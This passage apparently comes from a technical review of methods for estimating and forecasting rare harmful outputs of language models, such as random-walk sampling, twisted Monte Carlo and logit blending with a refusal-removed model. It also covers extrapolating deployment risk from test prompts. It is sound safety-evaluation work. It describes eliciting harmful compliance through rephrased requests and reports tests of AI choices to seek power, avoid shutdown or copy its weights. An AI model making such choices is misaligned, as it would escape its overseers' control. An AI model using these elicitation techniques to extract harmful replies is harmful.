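The tester could instead go up in 12 steps, multiplying by $e^{0.5\phi}$ each time. The constant is then the product of 12 moderate constants, and the tester can estimate it with an error of 10% from about 340 draws per step, or 4,100 in total. These draws must be independent samples from each intermediate distribution, which a language model can't produce directly.

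### Cutting an output and regrowing it

Dorman and colleagues define their series by exponential reweighting:

$$p_\lambda(y) = \frac{e^{-\lambda\phi(y)}\,p(y)}{Z(\lambda)}, \qquad Z(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\!\left[e^{-\lambda\phi(y)}\right]$$

The number $\lambda$ is called the bias. A bias of zero gives the original model, and a negative bias favors outputs with a high $\phi$. To sample from $p_\lambda$, they use transition path sampling, a random walk that physicists designed for the trajectories of moving systems. Each step works as follows.

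1. Pick a random position in the current output $y$ and delete everything after it.
2. Let the original model write a new ending, which gives $y'$.
3. Move to $y'$ with probability
$$\min\!\left(1,\ e^{-\lambda\,(\phi(y') - \phi(y))}\right)$$
and otherwise stay at $y$ and count it again.

This is the Metropolis-Hastings rule. The model's own probabilities cancel because the model wrote the new ending. (If outputs vary in length, the rule also includes the ratio of the old length to the new one.)

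In a conference talk, Dorman and colleagues illustrate the walk with the prompt "The sky is" and a score that rises as text gets harder to read. The current continuation, "blue and cloudy. What day is it?", scores −3.86. The model regenerates it as "blue, radiant and dazzling", which scores 2.26, a change the walk always accepts. The next proposal replaces "dazzling" with "cloudy" and scores 0.91. The walk has a 0.87 probability of accepting this proposal, which corresponds to a bias of about −0.1, but in the example the random draw results in a rejection and the text stays the same.

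Since the rule uses only $\phi$, the tester doesn't need token probabilities unless $\phi$ itself depends on them. Dorman and colleagues therefore suggest that outsiders could apply the method to models they can reach only through an API, provided the API lets them supply the beginning of a reply for the model to continue.

### Combining the samples

The tester runs the walk at several biases $\lambda_k$ and collects $N_k$ outputs at each, $N$ in total. A method from computational chemistry, the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR), treats the whole pool as draws from a single mixture. Each output gets the weight

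$$w(y) = \left[\sum_k \frac{N_k}{N}\,\frac{e^{-\lambda_k\phi(y)}}{Z(\lambda_k)}\right]^{-1}$$

and the estimated probability of the behavior is the average of $w(y)\,C(y)$ over the pool. The constants $Z(\lambda_k)$ are unknown, but each is an average over the original model's outputs, so the same weights can estimate it:

$$Z(\lambda_j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n w(y_n)\,e^{-\lambda_j\phi(y_n)}$$

The constants appear on both sides of these equations, so the program has to find values that satisfy all of them at once.

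For example, suppose that half of the pool comes from the original model and half from the distribution with a bias of −1, where $Z$ is 148. An output with $\phi = 0$ has a weight of 1.99, and one with $\phi = 10$ has a weight of 0.013. No weight can exceed 2, because the original model supplied half of the pool.

Neighboring distributions must overlap for this to work. Dorman and colleagues measure the overlap by the average probability that a draw from one distribution came from the next one instead, which they want to be at least 3%.

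### A test on children's stories

The experiment used TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on simple children's stories. It continued one 16-token opening about a rhinoceros with 100 tokens at temperature 1. One of the two properties was the log probability of the continuation. The other was the automated readability index:

$$\text{ARI} = 4.71\,\frac{\text{characters}}{\text{words}} + 0.5\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 21.43$$

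A score of 1 corresponds to readers aged five or six, and a score of 14 to university students. A high score is therefore used as a proxy for unwanted behavior in a model that writes for children. Dorman and colleagues capped the score at 15.

For each property, the walks went through ten biases in each direction, from weak to strong. At each bias, ten parallel chains each ran for 40,000 steps. A step rewrites 50 tokens on average, so the 8 million outputs took about 400 million tokens. For comparison, Dorman and colleagues used about the same number of tokens for 4.2 million plain draws. They also added 200,000 further plain draws to the pool.

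Plain sampling produced no outputs at many of the extreme values, while the combined estimates extended to probabilities several orders of magnitude lower. The lowest was about $10^{-14}$, according to the talk, in which Dorman and colleagues claim a $10^8$-fold improvement over plain sampling from roughly a million samples. The paper counts 8 million outputs, which would make the improvement closer to $10^7$-fold. Both figures divide the number of plain draws needed for one expected hit by the number of outputs used. Nobody has checked an estimate of $10^{-14}$ against ground truth, which would take far more than $10^{14}$ draws.

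Both distributions had clearly heavier tails than a Gaussian, so a tester who fitted a Gaussian to ordinary outputs would have underestimated how common extreme outputs were.

To compute error bars, Dorman and colleagues resampled whole chains with replacement 100 times, repeated the analysis each time, and took 96% intervals from the results. In the tails, these intervals were much narrower relative to the estimates than the intervals from plain draws. But they reflect only differences between chains, and there were few chains.

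As a second check, Dorman and colleagues used only the first half of each run. Most estimates changed little, but some in the tails changed by nearly their full size. They conclude that the tail estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude. Many of the changes were about as large as the error bars, so they recommend running longer chains rather than more chains. Extra chains reduce the random error but not the error from walks that have not yet reached their target distribution.

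### Chains that got stuck

Before combining the samples, Dorman and colleagues dropped the first 10% of each run and checked the rest with the Gelman-Rubin statistic. For long chains it is approximately

$$1 + \frac{\text{variance of the chains' averages}}{\text{average variance within a chain}}$$

Chains that have all settled into the same distribution have nearly equal averages, so the statistic is close to 1. Dorman and colleagues discarded every sample from any bias for which the statistic reached 1.1. In the talk's illustration, the samples from three biases are kept because their values are between 1.001 and 1.009, and those from the strongest bias are discarded because its value is 1.14.

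Strong biases fail because the walk reaches an extreme output and can't leave it. If the bias is −1 and the current output scores 15, a typical new ending that lowers the score to 3 is accepted with probability $e^{-12}$, or about one in 160,000, and a run has only 40,000 steps. Chains biased toward high readability scores often got stuck in repetitive text, such as an invented name that repeats the syllable "ru" dozens of times. The readability formula rates one enormous word as very difficult, and the model gives such repetition a fairly high probability. A bias toward a judge's harm score could similarly fill the tail with outputs that the judge scores incorrectly.

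The walk also rarely changes how an output begins. In a 100-token output, only about 5% of cuts alter the fifth token. Such an early cut also deletes almost everything that made the output extreme, so the walk usually rejects the result. This could matter for harmful replies, where the opening often determines whether the model complies. A chain that has found replies that refuse at first and then comply might never reach replies that comply immediately. If every chain missed the same replies, their averages would agree and the Gelman-Rubin statistic would wrongly indicate convergence.

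Dorman and colleagues propose some remedies they have not tested. One is parallel tempering, which lets chains at different biases swap their current outputs, so a stuck chain can receive an ordinary output. Another is to use a model that can fill in the middle of a text, so a step could change the opening and keep the ending.

The method needs a property with many possible values. With a yes-or-no behavior, the bias has no effect until the walk produces a hit, so the tester has to bias toward a graded substitute. Dorman and colleagues suggest a count of words that indicate unsafe text or a reward model's score for the reply. The estimate is less accurate if the substitute misses some forms of the behavior, as in multilevel splitting with a poor score. In their talk, they list testing the method on a safety measure in a larger model as future work.

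The biases may also need adjusting for each prompt. In shorter runs with four other story openings, the combined estimates reached further into the tails than plain sampling in nearly every case, but fell short in one tail of one opening.

### Guiding partial outputs

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) intervenes during generation, whereas the random walk edits finished outputs. The method generates $K$ outputs in parallel, one token at a time. After each token, it copies the promising ones and drops others, so the intermediate distributions are over partial outputs.

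A "twist function" $\psi_t$ rates the first $t$ tokens. The ideal rating is the probability that the original model, continuing from there, would end up showing the behavior:

$$\psi_t^*(y_{1:t}) = \Pr[\,C(y) = 1 \mid y_{1:t}\,]$$

If $q$ is the distribution that the program draws tokens from, each partial output gets the weight

$$w_t = \frac{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\cdot\frac{\psi_t(y_{1:t})}{\psi_{t-1}(y_{1:t-1})}$$

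where $\psi_0 = 1$ and the judge's verdict $C(y)$ replaces $\psi_t$ at the last token. The program chooses which outputs to copy in proportion to these weights. The estimate is the product, over all positions, of the average weight at each position. It is unbiased whatever the twist function is, but a poor twist function makes it vary more.

Suppose that 1% of replies begin with "Here", 1% of those are harmful, and no other replies are. The probability of a harmful reply is then $10^{-4}$. Out of 1,000 partial replies drawn from the original model, about ten begin with "Here". An accurate twist function gives these a weight of 0.01 and the rest a weight of zero, so the average weight is $10^{-4}$. The program then replaces all 1,000 with copies of those ten, and the model continues each copy separately. About ten of the copies become harmful replies, each with a final weight of $1/0.01 =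 100$, so the average final weight is 1. The product of the two averages is $10^{-4}$. Sampling 1,000 replies directly from the original model would have had only about a 10% chance of producing any harmful ones.

Nobody knows the ideal twist function for a real behavior, so Zhao and colleagues train a network to approximate it. Training raises the network's ratings of partial outputs from texts that show the behavior and lowers its ratings of partial outputs that the current ratings favor. The program can generate approximate examples of the behavior by weighting its own samples. It can also use the twist function to choose tokens, drawing each with probability proportional to $p \cdot \psi_t$.

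They tested this on a larger TinyStories model, looking for stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding such stories by plain sampling can take hundreds of thousands of draws, and importance sampling with the unmodified model as the proposal generally found none. Copying and dropping partial stories with a learned twist function eventually gave accurate estimates. Using the twist function to choose tokens gave accurate estimates with orders of magnitude fewer stories. Copying and dropping then made no further difference, so ordinary importance sampling with this better proposal distribution would have done as well.

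Zhao and colleagues also provide a check that ordinary importance sampling lacks. The logarithm of the estimate, averaged over many runs, is a lower bound on the logarithm of the true probability. It becomes an upper bound if the tester places one genuine instance of the behavior in the pool and protects it from being dropped. A large gap between the bounds shows that the estimate is unreliable.

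This can expose a form of the behavior that the proposal almost never produces. In the earlier example, harmful help has a probability of $10^{-5}$. Most runs of 1,000 draws include none of the replies that refuse at first and then help, so the estimate is $2 \times 10^{-6}$. If a run includes one, the estimate rises to $8 \times 10^{-4}$.

The instance has to be a random draw from the original model's harmful replies, not one the tester wrote. Finding it by naive sampling would take about 100,000 draws in this example, so the check is practical mainly where naive sampling is almost feasible. The check could also miss the problem, because one harmful reply in five complies immediately.

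Dorman and colleagues cite several later papers that use these tools to produce better outputs rather than to estimate risk. Loula and colleagues (2025) applied sequential Monte Carlo to writing under constraints. Karan and Du (2025) used a cut-and-regrow walk to draw outputs that have high probability under the model. Ji and colleagues (2026) pursued the same goal by estimating a modified distribution that serves as an ideal twist function.

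### Blending two models' logits

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), use intermediate distributions without reweighting anything. They pair Qwen 3 4B with an "abliterated" variant, a copy that rarely refuses because its refusal direction has been removed. At every token, their program runs both models and blends the logits:

$$z_\alpha = \alpha\,z_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\,z_{\text{variant}}$$

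At $\alpha = 0$ this is the variant, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the original model. They found that once the compliance rate is well below 1, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as $\alpha$ rises. They therefore measure the compliance rate at values of $\alpha$ where compliance is common and extend the line to $\alpha = 1$.

The procedure starts at $\alpha = 0.95$ and moves down in steps of 0.05, drawing ten replies at each value, until at least half comply. It then moves back up with up to 100 replies per value, stops when none comply, and fits the line. If fewer than two values of $\alpha$ yield any compliant replies, it returns $10^{-6}$. This happened for fewer than one prompt in 100.

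A simple case shows why the line could be nearly straight. Suppose compliance depends on a choice between two tokens, and the compliant one has a probability of 0.01% in the original model and 90% in the variant. Blending the logits makes the log odds of compliance exactly linear in $\alpha$, and for small probabilities the log odds and the log probability are almost the same.

| $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
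|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 90% | 34% | 2.9% | 0.17% | 0.01% |

But the procedure measures compliance mostly between 1% and 50%, where the curve has not fully straightened. A line fitted to the exact rates from $\alpha = 0.2$ to $\alpha = 0.6$ reaches 0.02% at $\alpha = 1$, twice the true value.

### What the HarmBench test measured

Pernice and Aranguri started with the 200 standard requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and sampled replies from Qwen 3 4B at temperature 1. They kept the requests that the model never complied with in 100 replies, then split these by whether it complied at least once in 100,000. Each method had to distinguish the two groups using far fewer draws. The score was the AUROC, the chance that a random request from the group with at least one compliant reply gets a higher estimate than a random request from the other group, with ties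 counting half.

Extrapolation matched naive sampling with up to 30 times fewer draws and scored higher than importance sampling. It needed 20 times fewer draws with 100 replies at every $\alpha$, and 28 times fewer with ten replies per value of $\alpha$ in the search and 100 in the fit.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so it would be the same if every estimate were 1,000 times too high. Pernice and Aranguri plot the extrapolated and observed rates for individual requests, but they don't report an average error. Perhaps compliance at a single intermediate $\alpha$ would sort the requests almost as well without fitting a line, but their comparison doesn't include this. The groups are also imperfect, because a request with an elicitation probability of $10^{-5}$ has a 37% chance of producing no compliance in 100,000 replies.

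However, the test gave naive sampling an advantage. It simulated draws using the compliance rates from the same 100,000 replies that defined the groups, so no draw could produce a hit for a request in the second group.

This test used a basic version of importance sampling that drew every reply from the full variant. This version left out the adjustments Angell and colleagues made to reduce variation in the weights, so the test doesn't show whether extrapolation would beat their version.

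### A slight curve in the line

Small departures from a straight line have large effects at $\alpha = 1$. Suppose compliance is 32% at $\alpha = 0.3$ and 1% at $\alpha = 0.6$. A line through these two points gives 5.6% at the midpoint and $10^{-4}$ at $\alpha = 1$. The table shows what happens if the true relation is a gentle parabola through the same points.

| Compliance at $\alpha = 0.45$ | Expected hits in 100 draws | True probability at $\alpha = 1$ |
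|---|---|---|
| 4.7% | 4.7 | $9.7 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| 5.6% (straight line) | 5.6 | $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| 6.7% | 6.7 | $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$ |

A difference of about one hit in 100 draws at the midpoint changes the answer tenfold. Distinguishing the second row from the third would take about 1,700 draws at the midpoint, even if the rates at the other two points were known exactly.

The line can bend either way. In the one-token case, it steepens toward the original model, so extrapolation overestimates the probability. Extrapolation gives too low an estimate if the line flattens, which happens when the behavior has a second form that blending hardly affects. Suppose the model refuses and then complies with probability $5 \times 10^{-4}$ at every $\alpha$. This form would appear about once in 2,000 draws, too rarely to influence the fit, but it would make the true probability six times the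 estimate of $10^{-4}$.

The stopping rule adds an upward bias. At a true rate of 0.3%, 100 draws have a 26% chance of including at least one hit. The procedure records a rate of 1% or more if there is a hit, and otherwise stops and leaves the point out.

Pernice and Aranguri tested one pair of models, and they acknowledge that the straight line is an empirical finding that may not hold elsewhere. Their method does not require the probability of a whole output, so it works with any pass-or-fail test, including a conversation of several turns with an automated attacker.

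### When more draws help

If the reply in the one-token case ends after that token, every hit from the variant has the same weight, and 1,000 reweighted draws estimate the probability of $10^{-4}$ with an error of about 1%. Extrapolating the line through $\alpha = 0.2$ to $0.6$ still gives $2 \times 10^{-4}$, and more draws at those values only reduce the noise around that estimate. Extra draws reduce the extrapolation's error only if the tester uses them to measure compliance closer to $\alpha = 1$.

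If the reply continues for 900 more tokens that don't affect compliance, and the log ratio between the two models varies by 0.1 per token, reweighting needs about 900,000 draws from the variant for an error of 10%. That is barely fewer than the million that naive sampling needs. Extrapolation is unaffected because it uses only the compliance rates. With a thousand draws, extrapolation is more useful, since its estimate is reliably twice the true value, while the reweighted estimate could be wrong by a much larger factor.

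The blended models could also serve as proposals for importance sampling, since the program computes their token probabilities anyway. In this example, reweighting samples from the blend at $\alpha = 0.4$ would take roughly 30,000 draws for an error of 10%, 30 times fewer than with the variant. The result would not depend on a straight line either.

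## Forecasting deployment risk from a small set of prompts

A developer may test a thousand prompts before releasing a service that receives a billion different ones, and the riskiest of those will probably be far riskier than anything in the test set. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to forecast how much riskier they will be. They measure how quickly the highest elicitation probabilities rise as a set of test prompts grows, and extend that trend to the size of the deployment. Most of them worked at Anthropic, and their tests used the company's Claude models.

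### Three kinds of deployment risk

Suppose that a service will answer $n$ prompts, each once, and that prompt $x_i$ has elicitation probability $r(x_i)$. The worst-query risk is the largest of these probabilities:

$$\max_{i} r(x_i)$$

The behavior frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold $\tau$:

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[\,r(x) > \tau\,]$$

The aggregate risk is the probability that at least one of the $n$ replies shows the behavior:

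$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(1 - r(x_i)\bigr)$$

If 999 of 1,000 prompts have an elicitation probability of $10^{-4}$ and one has 20%, the worst-query risk is 20%, the behavior frequency at a threshold of 10% is 1 in 1,000, and the aggregate risk is 27.6%. Without the 20% prompt, the worst-query risk falls to $10^{-4}$ and the behavior frequency to zero, but the aggregate risk is still 9.5%. A developer could therefore fix every prompt that often produces the behavior and still see it in deployment.

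### A line through the ten riskiest prompts

Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one in $n$ prompts reaches or exceeds, so the top 1% of prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least $Q(100)$. Jones and colleagues use $Q(n)$ as the forecast of the worst-query risk among $n$ prompts. Their procedure, the Gumbel-tail method, has five steps.

1. Estimate the elicitation probability $r$ of each of $m$ test prompts, by repeated sampling or a cheaper method such as importance sampling.
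2. Convert each one to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln r)$.
3. Sort the scores, and treat the $i$-th highest as the score that a share $i/(m+1)$ of all prompts would exceed.
4. Write $S(\psi)$ for the share of prompts above a score, and fit the line $\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$ to the ten highest scores.
5. Find the score at which the line gives $S = 1/n$, and convert it back with $r = e^{-e^{-\psi}}$.

Setting $S = 1/n$ in the line gives

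$$-\ln n = a\psi + b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \psi(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

The published formula has $\ln n - b$ in the numerator, which does not follow from the line above it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) uses the same method but has $\ln n + b$.

Suppose that the top 1% of prompts reach $10^{-8}$ and the top 0.1% reach $10^{-6}$. Their scores are −2.91 and −2.63, and the line through these two points has $a = -8.0$ and $b = -27.9$. When the number of prompts rises tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, $-\ln r$ falls by a quarter, from 18.4 to 13.8. It falls by another quarter with each further factor of ten, to 10.4 at 10,000 prompts and 7.8 at 100,000, so the forecasts are about $3 \times 10^{-5}$ and $4 \times 10^{-4}$. With the minus sign, the formula would give 99% at 10,000 prompts. Jones and colleagues could not have obtained their reported accuracy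 with that formula, so the minus sign is probably only a misprint.

The double logarithm keeps the forecast between 0 and 1, because a score can take any value and still correspond to a valid probability. In the example, the elicitation probability rises 100-fold as the number of prompts rises tenfold. If it kept rising at that rate, it would reach 1 at a million prompts and exceed 1 beyond that.

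The same line gives the other two risks. For the behavior frequency, the tester finds the $n$ at which $Q(n)$ equals the threshold. In the example, one prompt in 1.7 billion has an elicitation probability above 10%. For the aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment by drawing each prompt's elicitation probability at random, from the test set for ordinary prompts and from the line for the top $1/m$. If the line in the example described all prompts, the average elicitation probability would be about $3 \times 10^{-8}$. A deployment of 100 million prompts would then have a 95% chance of producing the behavior at least once, although the forecast elicitation probability of its riskiest prompt is only about 4%.

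### Why the tail might be straight

The method relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest of many random draws. If the distribution of the maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, converges as the number of draws grows, then by a standard theorem the limit is one of three types. The Gumbel type arises from tails that fall off roughly exponentially or somewhat faster, as a Gaussian's does. The Fréchet type arises from heavier tails, such as power laws, and the Weibull type from values that have a fixed upper bound.

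For a Gumbel distribution with location $\mu$ and scale $\beta$, the share of values above a high score is

$$S(\psi) = 1 - \exp\!\left(-e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}\right) \approx e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}$$

and its logarithm is a straight line with slope $-1/\beta$.

Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel type by analogy with language model training. When developers train a model with more compute, the logarithm of its average prediction loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the compute. Picking the best prompt from a larger set is also a form of optimization, so the best prompt's score might rise in the same way as the set grows. The analogy makes the assumption plausible, but it does not show that real prompts follow this pattern or that a thousand of them are enough to reach the linear part of the curve.

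A Gumbel limit also doesn't guarantee a straight tail. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the method needs the tail to stay nearly straight out to the size of the deployment, and that a Gaussian tail does not. The table compares the line in the example with a Gaussian distribution of scores that passes through the same two points.

| Number of prompts | Straight line | Gaussian scores |
|---|---|---|
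| 10,000 | $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 100,000 | $4.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| 1 million | $2.9 \times 10^{-3}$ | $6.2 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| 1 billion | 8.5% | 1.0% |

If the scores are Gaussian, the line's forecast is too high by a factor of less than two at 10,000 prompts, but by a factor of nearly nine at a billion. A tail heavier than exponential bends the other way, so the forecast is too low.

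A safeguard outside the model could put an upper limit on elicitation probabilities. If a filter blocks 99% of harmful replies regardless of the prompt, no elicitation probability can exceed 1%. The test prompts in the example have probabilities too far below that limit to reveal it, so the line would pass 1% at about 10 million prompts.

### Tests on Claude models

The first tests concerned misuse. For each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training write 100,000 prompts meant to draw out instructions. They removed prompts that already contained the key piece of information. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. The test sets had 100 to 1,000 prompts, and the simulated deployments had 10,000 to 90,000.

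The table compares the method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a Gaussian to all the scores rather than a line to the top ten. It gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast is typically wrong by a factor of ten. It also includes later tests on misaligned choices.

| Quantity | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, misuse | 1.67 | 2.37 |
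| Behavior frequency, misuse | 0.80 | 3.66 |
| Aggregate risk, misuse | 1.29 | 2.52 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behavior frequency, misaligned choices | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The Gumbel-tail method also improved more with larger test sets. As the number of prompts increased from 100 to 1,000, its average error for worst-query risk fell by 0.68, compared with 0.08 for the baseline. The baseline's error for behavior frequency rose from 3.3 to 4.0. The baseline underestimated worst-query risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the Gumbel-tail method.

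An average error of 1.67 powers of ten is still a factor of nearly 50. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports that 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk, but that figure covers only forecasts from 900 test prompts to 90,000. Across all settings, it was 72%. If this share and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.4 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 2,500. Forecasts are usually within a factor of ten but sometimes far off, and a developer who has only the forecast cannot tell which.

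Most of these tests also measured something narrower than harmful help. For worst-query and aggregate risk, the target was one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information, so the same information in a different word order did not count. For behavior frequency, the target was a single keyword that had to follow the prompt and a supplied beginning of the sentence. That setup is realistic only if an attacker can write the beginning of the model's reply. Angell and colleagues criticize the reliance on handcrafted targets and suggest using their own estimates of harmful output instead.

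Jones and colleagues ran one smaller test closer to real misuse. They sampled 100 to 500 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts per setting and checked whether the keyword appeared anywhere. The average error was only 0.17, or a factor of 1.5, but the deployments had at most 10,000 prompts and many of the probabilities were large. Assuming that the highest probability in the test set would not rise in deployment gave an error of 0.47. When the riskiest deployment prompt had a probability above 50% and no test prompt did, the method forecast a value above 50% three times out of four. That figure does not count false alarms, which a developer would also need to know about before delaying a release.

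The tests on misaligned choices used 107 two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown, or copying the model's weights elsewhere. These tests varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts for different professions and tones, and answered the questions under each. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline.

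Anthropic cites this comparison, but the method's advantage over the baseline was smaller when no system prompt in the test set had pushed the probability above 50%, which is where a forecast matters most. In those cases, the method's error was 14 points and the baseline's was 18. On measures that combined ten questions, the baseline was slightly more accurate, with an average error of 6 points against the method's 7. A model's choice between two written options is also weak evidence of what it would do when acting on its own.

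Forecasts can also help a red team decide how to spend its budget. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between two models for writing prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku, where one Sonnet prompt costs as much as 10 to 100 Haiku prompts. The forecasts were right about which model would find the riskier prompt in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that more often found it. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

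### What ten scores can determine

A fit to ten points is noisy even if the tail is exactly straight. The slope estimated from the ten highest of 1,000 scores has a standard error of about a third of its value. In the worked example, an error of that size moves the forecast for 100,000 prompts from $4 \times 10^{-4}$ down to $8 \times 10^{-5}$ or up to $1.6 \times 10^{-3}$.

The outcome would also vary between deployments even if a tester knew the line exactly. In 80% of deployments, the riskiest of 100,000 random prompts would have a probability between $1.8 \times 10^{-4}$ and $2.8 \times 10^{-3}$. No method could forecast that probability more precisely from the distribution alone.

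When Jones and colleagues averaged the behavior-frequency forecasts from many random test sets, the error for misuse fell from 0.80 to 0.38. Much of the error therefore comes from which prompts happen to be in the test set, and a developer with only one test set can't remove that error by averaging.

The method also has a consistent bias. Step 3 places the highest of $m$ scores at a share of $1/(m+1)$, which is correct on average. But the line uses the logarithm of the share, and the average of $-\ln S$ for the top score is about 0.58 higher than the method assumes. The top prompt is typically rarer than its assigned share implies, so scores appear to rise too quickly with rarity and the extended line is too high. Schwarzer and Niekum show that, for a straight tail and ten points, this makes the forecast too high on average at every deployment size. Other placement rules would remove the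 bias but not the noise.

This helps explain why only 34% of the misuse forecasts were too low. Jones and colleagues consider a method unbiased if 50% of its forecasts are too low, but the exact value of $Q(n)$ would be too low about 63% of the time, since the chance that at least one of $n$ prompts exceeds it is $1 - (1 - 1/n)^n$. The upward bias is therefore larger than the comparison with 50% suggests. This bias gives some protection against underestimates, but its size depends on the tail, so a developer cannot treat it as a known safety margin.

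Estimating the elicitation probabilities by sampling adds another upward bias. Suppose that all 1,000 test prompts have a true probability of 1% and the tester samples 100 replies to each. By chance, about 18 prompts will produce four or more hits, and about three of those will produce five or more. The top ten will seem to have probabilities of 4% or more, and the fitted line will rise from there, although no prompt in the deployment is above 1%. The tester could correct this by sampling more replies to the leading prompts. To reduce the amount of sampling, Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on prompts that are unlikely to reach the top ten.

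### Failures on real prompts

In the tests on Claude, the deployments were at most three powers of ten larger than the test sets, and the prompts in both came from the same source. Going from 1,000 prompts to 3 billion covers 6.5 powers of ten. Jones and colleagues argue that billions of prompts would need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale, but the difference between the straight line and the Gaussian in the earlier table grows with each power of ten.

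A rare kind of prompt is a more serious problem. In an example from Schwarzer and Niekum, one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request. A test set of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, while a deployment of 10 billion would contain about 100. The ten highest scores would then all come from ordinary prompts, so the line would describe only those. If a model's responses to common prompts reveal little about its responses to the rare kind, no other way of extending the curve would help.

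One test of the forecast used toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations. The target behavior was a reply that begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one plotted case, chosen to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude). The deployment set in that case was only about eight times the size of the test set, and the line used the top 50 scores rather than the top ten. On Claude the forecasts were usually too high, so a developer can't assume the error will be in a particular direction.

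Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a larger deployment set, forecast the risk on the deployment set from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecasting error. They tried this on a small model instructed to keep a password secret. The squared forecasting error on new passwords fell by a factor of about 60, and the model also became much less likely to reveal the password.

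The training needs a safeguard, because a model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In a version without one, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. A model could also learn to score well without being safer, for example by revealing the password in a later part of its reply that the score does not cover. The trained models passed a check for this, but the largest had only 8 billion parameters.

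### Does the trend describe the model or the prompts?

Pernice and Aranguri object that the trend in Jones and colleagues' results may depend more on how the prompts in a dataset vary in the harm they invite than on how the model's outputs are distributed in a given situation. The red-teaming test supports this objection. In one example, the worst-query risk rose faster with prompts written by Sonnet than with prompts written by Haiku, although the target model and the fixed answer were the same. In the extreme case, a test set of 1,000 copies of one prompt would show no upward trend.

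The slope of the tail depends on the model as well as the prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum changed the tail's shape by training the model on a fixed distribution of prompts. Developers can compare two models by running both on the same prompts, but forecasting a deployment's risk requires prompts like those users will send, with outputs sampled at the service's own decoding setting.

Even small differences in wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues asked another model, Grok-3, for 25 rewrites of each of 309 harmful requests, with no attempt to make them more effective. They then estimated this probability for each version. The table compares the original wording of two requests with the riskiest rewrite of each.

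| Request | Model | Original | Riskiest rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making someone feel inferior because of their gender | Phi-4 | $5.0 \times 10^{-12}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | $1.4 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 14% |
| Spreading xenophobic attitudes | Phi-4 | $9.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 19% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 28% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | $2.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | 45% |

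The lowest estimates come from importance sampling and may be far too low, so the largest ratios are doubtful. But plain sampling confirmed the overall pattern. With 100 replies to each of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of the riskiest rewrites. The figures were 5% and 31% for Phi-4, and 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. Each of these rewrites was the riskiest of 25, so a typical rewrite has a smaller effect. However, a user who rephrases a request after each refusal is in effect searching for the riskiest one.

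Angell and colleagues also used the rewrites to forecast the risk on prompts outside the test set. They did not fit a line. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of test prompts with an elicitation probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

Of the 7,725 rewrites, 30% went into the test set and the rest into a simulated deployment. The forecasts closely matched the results across a range of thresholds.

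The calculation assumes no particular shape for the tail, but it cannot forecast prompts riskier than the riskiest one in the test set. If three of 2,318 test prompts exceed the threshold, the forecast chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts will exceed it is 73%. If no test prompts exceed it, the forecast is zero for any number of new prompts. But at 95% confidence, finding none in 2,318 is compatible with a true share of about three in 2,318, which would give the same 73% chance.

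The random split also made the task easier. Each request had 25 rewrites, and 30% of the rewrites were in the test set, so nearly every prompt in the simulated deployment was a rewording of a request already in the test set. Keeping all the rewrites of a request on the same side of the split would have made the test harder and closer to a deployment in which users ask for new things.

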